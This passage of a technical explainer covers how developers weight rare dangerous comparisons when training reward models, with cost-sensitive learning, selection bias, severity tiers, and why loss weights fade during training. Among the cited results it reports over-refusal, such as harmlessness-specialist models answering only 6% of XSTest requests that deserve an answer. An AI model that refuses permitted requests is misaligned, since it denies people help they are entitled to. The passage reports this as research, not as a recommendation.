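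Zadrozny, Langford and Abe generalized this in 2003 by weighting every example in proportion to the cost of misclassifying it. If P is the original distribution and c the cost, the weighted distribution is P × c / (average c), so the error rate on the weighted data equals the expected cost on the original data divided by the average c. Reducing the error rate on the weighted data therefore reduces the expected cost on the original data.

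They also found that copying high-cost examples made models overfit, as Ling and Sheng report. They instead kept each example with probability c/Z, where c is the example's cost and Z is at least as large as the largest cost. With a cost weight of 20 and Z = 20, this keeps all 200 dangerous comparisons and about 4,990 of the ordinary ones. Dangerous comparisons then make up 3.9% of the sample, the same share they would have with weights. Each draw discards 95% of the ordinary data, so the method trains several models on different draws and combines them. This takes little compute with decision trees but a lot with reward models that have billions of parameters.

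These results carry over to pairs of responses if "the safe response is better" is the positive class. Under Elkan's rule, the safe response then ranks first unless the probability that it is better falls below 4.8%. This moves the cut-off for the reward gap from 0 to log(1/20), or −3.0.

This translation covers only weights that depend on the label, because Elkan's costs attach to the true class. A developer can also weight all comparisons of one kind equally, whichever response won, and this leaves the threshold at 50%. Reward models also differ from classifiers in that policy training responds to the size of the reward gap, whereas a classifier's output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold.

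Elkan also warns that cost tables are easy to get wrong. One published table for German loan applicants assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But when the bank refuses an applicant, it has the same money whether or not that person would have repaid, so both entries for refusal should be equal. This mistake doesn't change which loans the bank should approve, because, as Ling and Sheng show, adding a constant to both entries for the same true class never alters a decision.

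Counting the same help twice changes the ratio of losses. Suppose a full answer to a harmless chemistry question is worth 1 and a dangerous answer causes a loss of 1,000. If someone records the lost help as a loss from refusing and also records the help given as a gain from answering, the harmless question counts for 2 instead of 1, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to 500.

### Giving extra weight to votes for the safe response

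Take a comparison between a safe and a dangerous response, and let a share p of judges prefer the safe one. Votes for the safe response get the weight w and votes for the dangerous one get 1. With d as the safe response's score minus the dangerous one's, the expected loss is

−w p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Its derivative with respect to d is −w p (1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p) σ(d). This is zero when

σ(d) / (1 − σ(d)) = w p / (1 − p)

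The left side equals e^d, so the ideal gap is

d = log( p / (1 − p) ) + log w

A label-dependent weight of 20 adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the ideal reward gap of each pair it applies to. Giving every vote on a pair a weight of 20, whichever response it favors, leaves the ideal gap unchanged.

| Judges who prefer the safe response | Ideal gap, all votes weighted 20 | Ideal gap, only safe votes weighted 20 | Probability the second model gives to "safe preferred" |
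|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 50% | 0 | 3.00 | 95% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 4.09 | 98% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5.94 | 99.7% |

The top row reproduces Elkan's threshold. The model scores the safe response higher unless more than 20 in 21 judges prefer the dangerous one. With this weighting, the model's probabilities no longer match the votes, so it is not calibrated. Elkan recommended fitting standard classifiers to the data as given and applying the misclassification costs afterwards.

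The reward gap grows only with the logarithm of the weight, so the weight is a blunt way to express severity. Making it 1,000 times larger adds only 6.9 to the gap. But small changes in the gap can have large effects on the policy, because the optimal policy's odds between two responses scale with e^(gap/β). A label-dependent weight of w therefore multiplies those odds by an extra w^(1/β). With β = 0.5, a weight of 20 changes the odds by a factor of 400. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 10 trillion. So unless β = 1, a weight chosen to reflect how much worse one error is than another changes the policy's odds by a different factor.

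The developer can separately set the ratio between the weights on the two labels and their overall level. The ratio determines the shift in the ideal gap, and the overall level determines how much these pairs count relative to all the others. Weights of 20 and 1 shift the gap by 3.0 and increase the pairs' influence on the shared parameters, while weights of 1 and 1/20 produce the same shift but reduce that influence.

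The shift also depends on disagreement between judges. If every judge prefers the safe response, no finite gap is ideal with or without the weight, and a label-dependent weight acts like a weight on the whole pair. The shift does not apply to comparisons between two dangerous responses either, and these could be the majority, as they were in the Llama 2 safety data.

The two kinds of weight have similar effects in a model that cannot detect danger. The crude model of the previous section, which could detect only whether a response complies in full, over-refuses with either one. Its predicted probability of preferring compliance is 20% with a weight of 20 on all 200 dangerous comparisons, and 17% with the same weight on only the 190 votes for the safe response.

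### Selecting comparisons by content or by outcome

Choosing which comparisons to keep is also a form of weighting, since a discarded comparison has a weight of zero. Economists worked out when this is harmless. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, studied surveys that sample people according to a choice they have already made. They observe that interviewing public transport users at the station and drivers at the car park is often cheaper than visiting commuters at home. But the surveyor then decides how many drivers the sample contains, so the drivers' share of the sample can't be used to estimate the share of commuters who drive.

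Imbens (1992), in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, sets out the algebra. Let x be the circumstances and i the choice. If the surveyor selects people by x alone, the probability of an observation is P(i | x) × q(x), where q is the altered mix of circumstances. Taking logarithms splits this into two terms, and the term with q drops out because it contains none of the parameters being fitted. If the surveyor selects people by their choice instead, each P(i | x) is multiplied by H(i)/Q(i), the choice's share of the sample divided by its share of the population, and this factor doesn't drop out.

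For a reward model, x is the prompt with its two responses and i is the label. A developer can search for prompts about weapons, or for responses that contain destructive commands, and keep every comparison found without changing the ideal gaps. Selecting by the label does change them. Suppose judges have made 1,000 comparisons of one kind and 80% favour the safe response. The developer keeps all 800 of those but only 50 of the other 200, perhaps assuming that most votes for the dangerous response are mistakes. The safe response's share rises to 94% in the kept data, and the ideal gap doubles from 1.39 to 2.77. The gap grows by log 4 because the developer kept safe votes at four times the rate of the others.

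Manski and Lerman correct for this by weighting each observation by Q/H, a formula given in *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, the guide to the statistical package choicer. In this example, safe votes get a weight of 0.80/0.94 = 0.85 and the others get 0.20/0.059 = 3.4, which restores the original balance. The correction requires the true shares Q, so a developer who no longer has the full set of votes needs to estimate them from a random sample of comparisons with fresh labels.

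A label-dependent weight reverses this correction and introduces the bias that Manski and Lerman wanted to remove. Adding that bias is reasonable when the developer has decided that the votes are too permissive and knows the size of the shift, but it is a problem when the developer does so by accident.

A developer can easily select comparisons by label without meaning to. Annotators may write "dangerous" in their comments mostly when they reject a response, so searching the comments for that word would select by label. Searching for comparisons that the current reward model gets wrong also selects by label. Suppose 75% of judges prefer A to B and the model ranks A first. The labels it gets "wrong" all come from the 25% who prefer B, and a new model fitted only to those would learn the minority view. In *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019)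 mention a related side effect of giving hard examples more weight: mislabelled ones gain influence. Developers can avoid the selection bias by collecting new labels for the selected pairs and dropping the old ones.

Selecting by outcome is easier to deal with in a logit model, such as Bradley–Terry, because it distorts only the constants (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006, *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*). A constant is the advantage that an option such as driving has regardless of its price or travel time. The responses in a comparison come in arbitrary order, so the Bradley–Terry model has no such constant. The nearest equivalent is a fixed bonus for being the safe response. A network that recognises danger can learn that bonus without changing how it scores other features, but one that recognises danger poorly will attach the bonus to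 features that often accompany safe responses, such as hedging or brevity.

This exception also requires the logit model to be true. Xie and Manski (1989) advise researchers who doubt this to use Manski and Lerman's weights. Bierlaire and colleagues simulated travellers whose choices followed a more complicated model, and drew a sample in which train users made up 60% instead of their true 13.4%. Fitting without a correction gave significantly wrong values for most parameters, not just the constants.

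### Rules of thumb

Many developers will have no estimates of use or cost and will fall back on a formula based on counts. The simplest weights each kind of comparison by the inverse of its frequency. Cui and colleagues report that this often works poorly on large, realistic image collections, and that some researchers use the inverse square root instead. They propose a family of weights that runs from equal weighting to full inverse frequency:

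w ∝ (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ)

Here n is the number of examples of a kind, and β is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the penalty in policy training. At β = 0 every kind gets the same weight, and as β approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency. The formula comes from a simple model of redundancy in which a kind contains N distinct prototypes, and each new example either repeats a prototype already covered or adds a new one. If the first n − 1 examples cover E prototypes on average, the next one is a repeat with probability E/N, so the expected coverage grows to 1 + βE, with β = (N − 1)/N. Applying this step repeatedly, starting from one example, gives an expected coverage of (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), which Cui and colleagues call the effective number of samples. They distinguish it from effective sample size, which concerns statistical precision.

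For the running example, the rules give these weights for a dangerous comparison relative to an ordinary one:

| Rule | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| Effective number, β = 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 5.5 |
| Inverse square root | 22 |
| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 50 |
| Inverse frequency | 499 |

The spread shows that counts alone don't determine the weight, which depends mostly on the choice of β. Cui and colleagues use one β for all classes because they have no good way to estimate N for each, although everyday requests are surely more varied than requests for nerve agents.

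Inverse-frequency weighting gives every tag the same total weight, so the result depends on how the comparisons are tagged. With one tag for ordinary comparisons and one for dangerous ones, the dangerous comparisons get half of the total weight, which is what weighting by frequency would give them if half of all comparisons were dangerous. Splitting the dangerous tag into four hazards raises their share to 80%, even though the data and the danger are unchanged.

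Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such weights in a preference loss. Their PVminerLLM2 models label passages in patients' messages with codes such as "shared decision". They trained the models with a variant of DPO, a method that applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy without a separate reward model. They gave each example the weight of its rarest code, smoothed with the effective-number formula. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding only these weights to the basic method raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 72.65 to 74.68. A term that kept the model's confidence in correct answers from falling raised it to 78.79.

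The complete method helped some rare codes greatly and hurt others. One patient code gained 28 points, while "build trust", with 37 examples, fell from 50 to 33. Fodeh and colleagues attribute the drops to how they built their pairs, which can over-correct between similar codes. They made the rejected answers by corrupting expert annotations, so the preferred answers were correct by construction. Labels on real dangerous comparisons are less reliable, so the modest gain from weighting would probably be smaller there.

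### Severity tiers and caps

With a single cost weight of 20, a deleted test file counts as much as a chemical weapon. Dangerous comparisons can instead be sorted into a few tiers, each with its own cost weight. The numbers below are invented, but as in the running example, dangerous comparisons make up 0.2% of the data and 1% of use overall.

| Kind of comparison | Number in the data | Number per 100,000 in use | Frequency weight | Cost weight | Product | Total weight |
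|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,800 | 99,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 99,000 |
| Recoverable damage | 150 | 800 | 5.3 | 5 | 27 | 4,000 |
| Permanent data loss | 40 | 190 | 4.75 | 50 | 238 | 9,500 |
| Weapons advice | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Ten comparisons now make up 47% of the total weight. A wrong label on one of them counts as much as 10,000 wrong labels on questions of tone.

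Ackermann and colleagues' error bound shows why the largest weight matters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's expected loss exceeds the best achievable by no more than

4WR + WC √( 2 log(2/δ) / n )

where W is the largest weight, C the largest possible loss, n the number of comparisons and R a measure of how flexible the model family is. Both terms are proportional to W. If the largest weight goes from 10 to 100, it takes 100 times as many comparisons to bring the second term back to where it was. This is a worst-case limit and not a forecast, but it gives a reason to cap the weights.

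The simplest cap replaces every weight above some maximum with that maximum. Capping the table's weights at 100 reduces the dangerous comparisons' share of the total from 53% to 8%. It also gives permanent data loss and weapons advice the same weight, which erases the distinction the tiers were meant to express.

Kimura and Hino describe two smoother methods for frequency weights. One raises the weight to a power between 0 and 1, so that a power of 0.5 turns a weight of 5 into 2.2. The other divides by a mixture of the two distributions:

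w = P_use / [ (1 − λ) P_data + λ P_use ]

This cannot exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 and the weight of 5 becomes 3.6. Both methods introduce some bias in exchange for stability. Applying either one to the product of the two weights would also shrink the cost weight, which represents the developer's judgment of how bad the mistake is.

A cap can also apply to a group of comparisons. Limiting the total weight of all comparisons from one prompt prevents a single ranked list from dominating. Limiting the dangerous comparisons to a share s of the total weight fixes their average weight at 499 × s/(1 − s), which is 55 for a share of 10%. Kimura and Hino suggest choosing among such limits by comparing the resulting models on held-out data, with the full frequency weights applied to the loss. That works tolerably for the 150 comparisons in the mildest tier. With only ten weapons comparisons,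 five-fold cross-validation would test each model on two examples from that tier.

Tiers can be encoded in the labels instead. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare clips of simulated driving and to say whether safety was the reason for their choice. A preference for safety reasons could be labelled 1, and any other preference 0.75. Training with a label of 0.75 stops widening the gap between the clips' predicted rewards once it reaches log 3, or about 1.1, but a label of 1 sets no such limit. If there are several kinds of hazard, each gets its own label value. They found that this could improve the kind of safety the user emphasised, sometimes at the expense of driving performance or other kinds of safety.

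A person or a model has to assign the tiers. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to order responses by how severely they violate a guideline. In the paper's ablations, most of the improvement came from adding training data with graded severity. The same process generated the training and test pairs, so the model may be less accurate on new hazards.

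### Pricing a catastrophe

Cost-sensitive classification takes the cost of each kind of error as given. Ling and Sheng suggest asking domain experts for these costs, which is reasonable for a loan or a missed tumour. For a catastrophe, the expert has to multiply a very large harm by the very small and poorly known probability that one wrong ranking leads to that harm.

Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage, and the chance that a single misranked comparison leads to one is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. The expected harm is then between $1,000 and $100,000. If a wrong ranking on a question of tone costs 10 cents, the cost weight is between 10,000 and 1 million. Experts could easily disagree about the probability by more than this factor of 100, and some would object to putting a dollar figure on deaths at all.

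The estimate matters little for training, because any sensible cap is far below the whole range of estimates. Under a cap of 100, cost weights of 10,000 and 1 million produce the same reward model. The weight then depends on the number of examples and the reliability of their labels rather than on the size of the catastrophe.

Developers can also set the weights without first deciding how much worse a dangerous mistake is than a harmless one. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, studied classifiers for which the relative severity of errors was unknown. Resampling the data, moving the decision threshold and changing the weight on each kind of error all produced classifiers on the same curve of hits against false alarms. For a reward model, a developer could train versions with several label-dependent weights and count both kinds of error for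 each. Suppose one version misranks 20 dangerous comparisons and 500 harmless ones in a test set, and another misranks 8 and 1,100. Choosing the second means accepting 600 more mistakes on harmless comparisons to avoid 12 on dangerous ones, which implies that a dangerous mistake is at least 50 times as bad. People who can't agree on an exact ratio may still be able to agree on whether 50 is too low.

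## Putting the weights into training, and why their effect can fade

Developers can apply a weight of 10 in four ways. They can multiply the loss on each dangerous comparison by 10, show each one ten times (oversampling), keep only a tenth of the ordinary comparisons (downsampling), or put a fixed number of dangerous comparisons in every batch (the group of examples a network processes before each update). In the running example, all four raise the dangerous comparisons' share of the total weight from 0.2% to about 2%. They differ in how evenly they spread that weight across batches, how many times the network is updated, and how often it sees the same pair.

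### Four ways to apply the same weight

The table is calculated for batches of 512 pairs, the size Meta used for Llama 2's reward models. The third column is the total weight of the dangerous pairs in a batch, where an ordinary pair has a weight of 1.

| Method | Updates in one pass | Dangerous weight per batch (mean ± standard deviation) | Times each dangerous pair appears | Ordinary pairs used |
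|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the loss by 10 | 195 | 10.2 ± 10.1 | 1 | 99,800 |
| Show each dangerous pair ten times | 199 | 10.1 ± 3.1 | 10 | 99,800 |
| Keep a tenth of the ordinary pairs | 20 | 10.1 ± 3.1 | 1 | 9,980 |
| Put ten dangerous pairs in every batch | 199 | 10 ± 0 | 10 | 99,800 |

A weight in the loss makes the updates noisy, because about 36% of batches contain no dangerous comparison and the rest contain one or more, each with ten times the usual weight. Oversampling cuts this variation to about a third. A fixed mixture removes it, though which dangerous comparisons appear still varies from batch to batch.

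The weight also acts as a higher learning rate for the comparisons that carry it. Suppose a pair starts with a reward gap of −4, and an update with a weight of 1 raises the gap by the size of the loss's derivative with respect to it. Ten separate updates bring the gap to 1.7, because the derivative shrinks as the gap rises. A single update with a weight of 10 uses the derivative at −4 for the whole step and takes the gap to 5.8. Since the network uses the same parameters for other pairs, this overshoot disturbs their scores too. Lowering the learning rate prevents the overshoot but slows down learning from the ordinary comparisons.

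Common training software can weaken a loss weight without warning. Many developers clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a set length. Batches with a heavily weighted pair exceed that limit most often, so clipping reduces the weight's effect and also shrinks the contribution of the ordinary pairs in the same batch.

The Adam optimiser, a standard choice for language models, can cancel a loss weight because it divides each parameter's recent average gradient by that gradient's typical size. If only dangerous comparisons affect a parameter, multiplying their loss by 10 multiplies both quantities by 10 and leaves the step unchanged. Such a parameter needs little extra weight anyway, because if the dangerous gradients all point the same way, it moves at about 70% of full speed with an average of one dangerous pair per batch and 95% with ten. The weight still matters for parameters that dangerous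 and ordinary comparisons both affect, because it changes which kind dominates the average gradient.

Some code divides each batch's loss by the sum of the weights in that batch. With 512 pairs this is nearly harmless, but when training large models, each chip often processes only a few pairs at a time. If a chip handles eight pairs and one has a weight of 100, that pair gets 100/107 of the weight in the chip's average loss, compared with 1/8 for a pair in a batch with no dangerous comparisons, so its effective weight is only about 7.5. With one pair per chip, the weight would cancel completely. Dividing by a constant instead avoids the problem.

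Oversampling and fixed mixtures repeat the dangerous pairs, which makes them easier to memorise. At ten dangerous pairs per batch, all 200 are used every 20 batches, and each appears ten times in one pass through the ordinary data. If dangerous pairs fill 10% of each batch, each appears about 50 times. A loss weight avoids this repetition, but one very large update can also fit the model to the details of a single pair.

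Downsampling avoids both repetition and large updates, but it discards 90% of the ordinary labels and leaves only 20 updates. A developer could run ten passes, each with a different tenth of the ordinary pairs. The network would then train on every ordinary pair once and every dangerous pair ten times, as with oversampling.

A compromise is to put three dangerous pairs in every batch and give each a loss weight of about 3.4. This gives them the same average influence with three passes through the dangerous data instead of ten. When the two methods are combined, their effects multiply, so drawing dangerous pairs five times as often and giving them a loss weight of 5 amounts to a weight of 25.

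### Experiments with the mixture

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested both the mixture and the loss weight. Their crowdworkers produced helpfulness comparisons by asking a model for assistance and choosing the better answer, and harmlessness comparisons by trying to provoke bad behaviour and marking the more harmful answer.

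In the mixture experiment, each reward model was trained on 42,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with the harmlessness share varying across models from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did significantly worse than chance on the other. This would be expected if the helpfulness comparisons mostly favor full answers and the harmlessness comparisons mostly favor holding back. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture.

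In the weighting experiment, Bai and colleagues multiplied the harmlessness loss by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Going from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The average of helpfulness and harmlessness accuracy was higher at a weight of 2 or 3 than at 1. Their main data set had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If the two losses are sums over comparisons, a weight of 2 or 3 gives helpfulness and harmlessness roughly equal influence.

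Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models do this better. This fits the behavior of the crude model that could detect only full compliance, which improved on dangerous comparisons only by getting worse on ordinary ones. A model that can tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones gives up less accuracy on one kind to improve on the other.

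These experiments did not test what happens when harmlessness comparisons are rare. Their smallest nonzero share was 10%, or 4,200 comparisons, whereas a share of 0.2% would have been 84. A large model may easily separate harmful from reasonable requests with thousands of examples but fail with 84.

Meta fitted two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons were especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

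Training mostly on safety data improved safety accuracy only modestly. On Meta's safety test set, the safety model ranked 64.5% of pairs correctly and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Where annotators had called one response "significantly better", the figures were 94.3% and 89.9%. On the helpfulness test set, the safety model scored 56.2% and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Meta could accept the safety model's lower accuracy on helpfulness because it had a separate model for that.

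Meta also varied the amount of safety data from 0 to 100% when tuning the chat model itself, and very unsafe answers became rarer as the amount grew. That experiment added new examples, so it doesn't show that putting heavier weights on a fixed set of examples would have the same effect.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models, one for each combination of six base models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, three random seeds, and three training sets (helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both). The models trained on both often did worse on a given objective than the corresponding model trained for that objective alone.

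To measure the loss, they took the test items that at least one specialist got right and calculated what share the mixed model also got right. The average was 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks, only 12 and 7 points above the 50% that random guessing would retain on two-way comparisons. Retention also varied widely by task. Mixed models retained 87% on refusing offensive requests but only 33% on DoNotAnswer. When mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores.

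Nearly half of the neurons most active on helpfulness data were also among those most active on harmlessness data. These shared neurons made up less than 5% of the network. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activity from specialist models into a mixed model, and activity from the helpful specialist pushed the mixed model's scores in the opposite direction to activity from the harmless one. In models of this size, a heavier weight on one goal probably changes which goal controls the shared neurons. Results from Bai and colleagues suggest the conflict would be milder in a much larger model.

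Extreme specialization in harmlessness doesn't help either. The harmlessness specialists were right on 99% of the XSTest requests that deserve a refusal, but on only 6% of those that deserve an answer.

### Why a weight can lose its effect

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. At first the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of pictures they classified as dogs no longer varied with the class weights. Networks trained with different class weights agreed with each other about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed.

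When the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels, the network could still fit all of them, and the effect of the weights faded as before.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, traced the fading to the shape of the loss. For a correctly ranked pair with a large gap d, the loss −log σ(d) is close to e^(−d). Multiplying it by w gives

w × e^(−d) = e^(−(d − log w))

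so a weight has the same effect as making the gap smaller by log w. Even for a weight of 256, that is only 5.5.

Now suppose the network ranks every training pair correctly. It can lower every loss at once by scaling up its scores, and gradient descent keeps doing so. Write each gap as c × m, where c is the common scale and m is the pair's gap at a scale of 1. The influence of pair 1 relative to pair 2 is then about

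(w₁ / w₂) × e^(−c(m₁ − m₂))

At c = 1, a dangerous pair with m = 1.5 and a weight of 256 has 155 times the influence of an ordinary pair with m = 1 and a weight of 1. At c = 11 their influence is about equal, and at c = 20 the dangerous pair has about 1/86 the influence of the ordinary one. As the scale c grows, only the pairs with the smallest m still matter. Training ends up making the smallest gap as large as possible relative to the size of the network's parameters, and no bounded weight changes that solution.

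Xu and colleagues prove this for linear models and, with a vanishingly small penalty on the parameters, for a class of neural networks. For reward models, their argument implies that the effect of the weights fades fastest on dangerous pairs that are easy to rank, such as a flat refusal against a complete recipe. Two agent records that differ in one destructive command would keep a small reward gap, so they would continue to influence training whatever their weight.

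Weights retain their effect on data that the model cannot rank perfectly. For linear models, Xu and colleagues split the data into a part the model can separate and a part it cannot, and show that the weights permanently affect the solution on the second part. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, found the same contrast in a small replication that trained classifiers to separate two interlocking crescents of points. After 10,000 passes, the weights still shifted a classifier that could draw only a straight line, but not a small neural network that could separate the crescents.

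A developer can make the votes on dangerous comparisons impossible to fit perfectly by collecting several on each pair. If 19 judges prefer the safe response and one prefers the dangerous one, no network can fit all 20 votes, because it scores the same two responses each time. The best reward gap between them is therefore finite, and a label-dependent weight of 20 keeps adding 3.0 to it however long training lasts. With only one vote per pair, a large network can fit every vote, and this increase eventually disappears.

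### What carries over to a single pass

Reward model training usually stops long before this limit. In a single pass over the data, every batch is new to the network, so training accuracy is roughly the same as held-out accuracy. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues scored between 67% and 74% on its test sets. The effect of the weights fades when a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, and a model with that accuracy is far from doing so.

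When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle with the more extreme weights. Developers normally use three or four passes for this task.

The theory also predicts that the weights' effect fades slowly. For linear models, Xu and colleagues show that after t updates, the distance between the trained model and the solution that ignores the weights is at most proportional to 1/log t. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of updates. In the running example, one pass through the data takes 195 updates, so halving the bound reached after one pass would take about 38,000 updates, or 195 passes. Reward models are not linear, so this is only a rough guide.

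Bai and colleagues trained each model for a single pass over the data in their weighting experiments. A weight of 10 still had a measurable effect on the model with 52 billion parameters, though a smaller one than on the small model. Training time cannot explain the difference, since both models made one pass, so the larger model's greater capacity is the likelier reason.

This reassurance is weaker if a developer repeats the dangerous pairs. After seeing each one ten times, the network may fit all 200 while it still gets many ordinary pairs wrong. A dangerous pair with a gap of 6 and a weight of 10 has a weighted derivative of 0.025, compared with 0.119 for an ordinary pair with a gap of 2. The dangerous pairs then contribute little to training, even if the model would fail on new ones. A developer can detect this by plotting the average derivative, 1 − σ(d), for the dangerous pairs during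 training. If it falls close to zero while the loss on held-out dangerous pairs stays high, a larger weight will not help.

### Ways to preserve the effect

Early stopping works because it ends training before the scores grow large. L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, works similarly, by limiting the common scale c. If c were held at 5 in the example above, the dangerous pair would keep 21 times the influence of the ordinary one.

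Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not, and it does not limit the scale. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals between layers, also restored some of the effect, for reasons they could not fully explain.

If a developer relies on regularisation to preserve the effect of a weight of 20, that effect depends on a penalty the developer probably chose for other reasons. Nobody has a rule for choosing a penalty that gives the weight its intended effect. In Vo's replication, L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of weighting when the training data had equal numbers of cats and dogs, but made no difference when one class was rarer. Xu and colleagues add that a stronger effect on the training data need not mean better performance on new data, because the penalty also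 changes the gaps between scores.

Downsampling had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. When they removed most of the pictures of one class, the network kept favouring the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. According to the theory, this is because downsampling removes some of the close cases that determine the final solution, while copying or weighting examples removes none. Getting a lasting effect this way in a reward model would mean discarding most of the ordinary data.

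Group-robust training adjusts the weights during training, so the developer doesn't have to choose them in advance. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into groups and minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss. After each batch, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's current loss and η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. But if the network fits all its training data, every group's training loss is low, so the algorithm has nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with strong regularisation or early stopping.

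This method could move the weights the wrong way if applied directly to a reward model, because raw losses also reflect disagreement between judges. With the earlier losses of 0.57 on ordinary comparisons and 0.45 on dangerous ones, the algorithm would shift weight to the ordinary comparisons. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss for each kind leaves 0.008 and 0.25, so the algorithm shifts weight to the dangerous comparisons, as intended.

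### Learning the weights from a target set

Several recent methods compute a weight for each comparison instead of asking a developer to choose one. They need a standard other than the training loss, because when Xu and colleagues let a second model learn the weights by minimising the same loss as the classifier, the weights drifted towards a constant. The recent methods therefore use a separate target set, a smaller collection of comparisons on which the finished reward model should do well.

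*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with weights based on the model's uncertainty and on disagreement between predictions, then refines them to maximise performance on validation data. A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way on 50,000 samples scored 90.5% on RewardBench, similar to models trained on far more data.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that works on a larger scale. The method trains a reward model with the current weights, measures its loss on the target set, and differentiates back through the training steps to find how a small change in each weight would have changed that loss. It then adjusts the weights and repeats. To save computation, it updates the weights after each segment of training, typically a tenth or a twentieth of a run.

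They started with about 155,000 votes from the chatbot comparison site Arena and used a target set of 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. Learned weights reduced the loss on separate test comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557. The method can also learn a formula that computes a comparison's weight from text embeddings of its prompt and responses, so new comparisons get weights without further optimisation.

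Driss and colleagues also learned weights on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and reused them to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. They trained the larger models for a single weighted pass over the data, and the weights improved all of them. This is the best evidence so far that weights on individual comparisons still work under the usual training schedule, but the target sets contained expert and technical questions and no safety data.

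A short calculation shows why that matters. One gradient step on comparison i, with weight w_i and learning rate η, changes the target loss by about

−η × w_i × (∇L_target · ∇ℓ_i)

where ℓ_i is the comparison's own loss and the dot measures how far the two gradients point the same way. A comparison gains weight if learning from it helps on the target set and loses weight if it hurts.

If the target set contains only technical questions where complete answers win, a comparison in which a refusal beats a recipe for a nerve agent may well push the shared parameters in the opposite direction. The method would then lower the weight of the comparison the developer wanted to emphasise.

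If the developer only adds a few dangerous cases to the target set, the original problem of equal weighting reappears there. If dangerous cases make up 0.2% of a target set of 6,796, or about 14 cases, they contribute about 0.2% of the average target loss when their losses are typical. The developer therefore has to give them a separate term in the target loss and decide how much that term counts, so a learned weight still depends on a human judgment about severity.

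Wang, Donoway and Murfet encountered a version of this problem in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026). They wanted a reward model to stop favouring long and heavily formatted answers. Their method estimates the susceptibility of a test loss to each training pair, meaning how much the loss would change if the pair counted slightly more. They sample many variants of the trained model's parameters and measure how the test loss and the pair's loss vary together. They then solve for the pair weights that should move the test losses in a chosen direction, and train a new model with those weights.

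The test losses came from RM-Bench, which pairs better and worse answers written in different styles. A comparison is Easy when the better answer is longer or more formatted, and Hard when the worse answer is. The first version of the method used one loss for each difficulty level, pooled over all subjects, and aimed to lower the Hard loss while allowing the Easy loss to rise. On a model with 9 billion parameters, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points.

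The damage appeared in the safety results, where accuracy on Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for harmless requests that should be answered. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 of the 74,508 training pairs, in which a full answer was preferred to a much shorter refusal. These pairs look like examples of length bias, and the method cut their average weight to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept all of the improvement on Hard comparisons.

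Splitting the target into separate losses for five domains, including the two kinds of safety request, reduced the fall to 1.7 points. However, the gain on Hard comparisons shrank to 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. The target had included the safety requests from the beginning, but pooling them with everything else meant that the optimisation had no separate measure of the loss on them.

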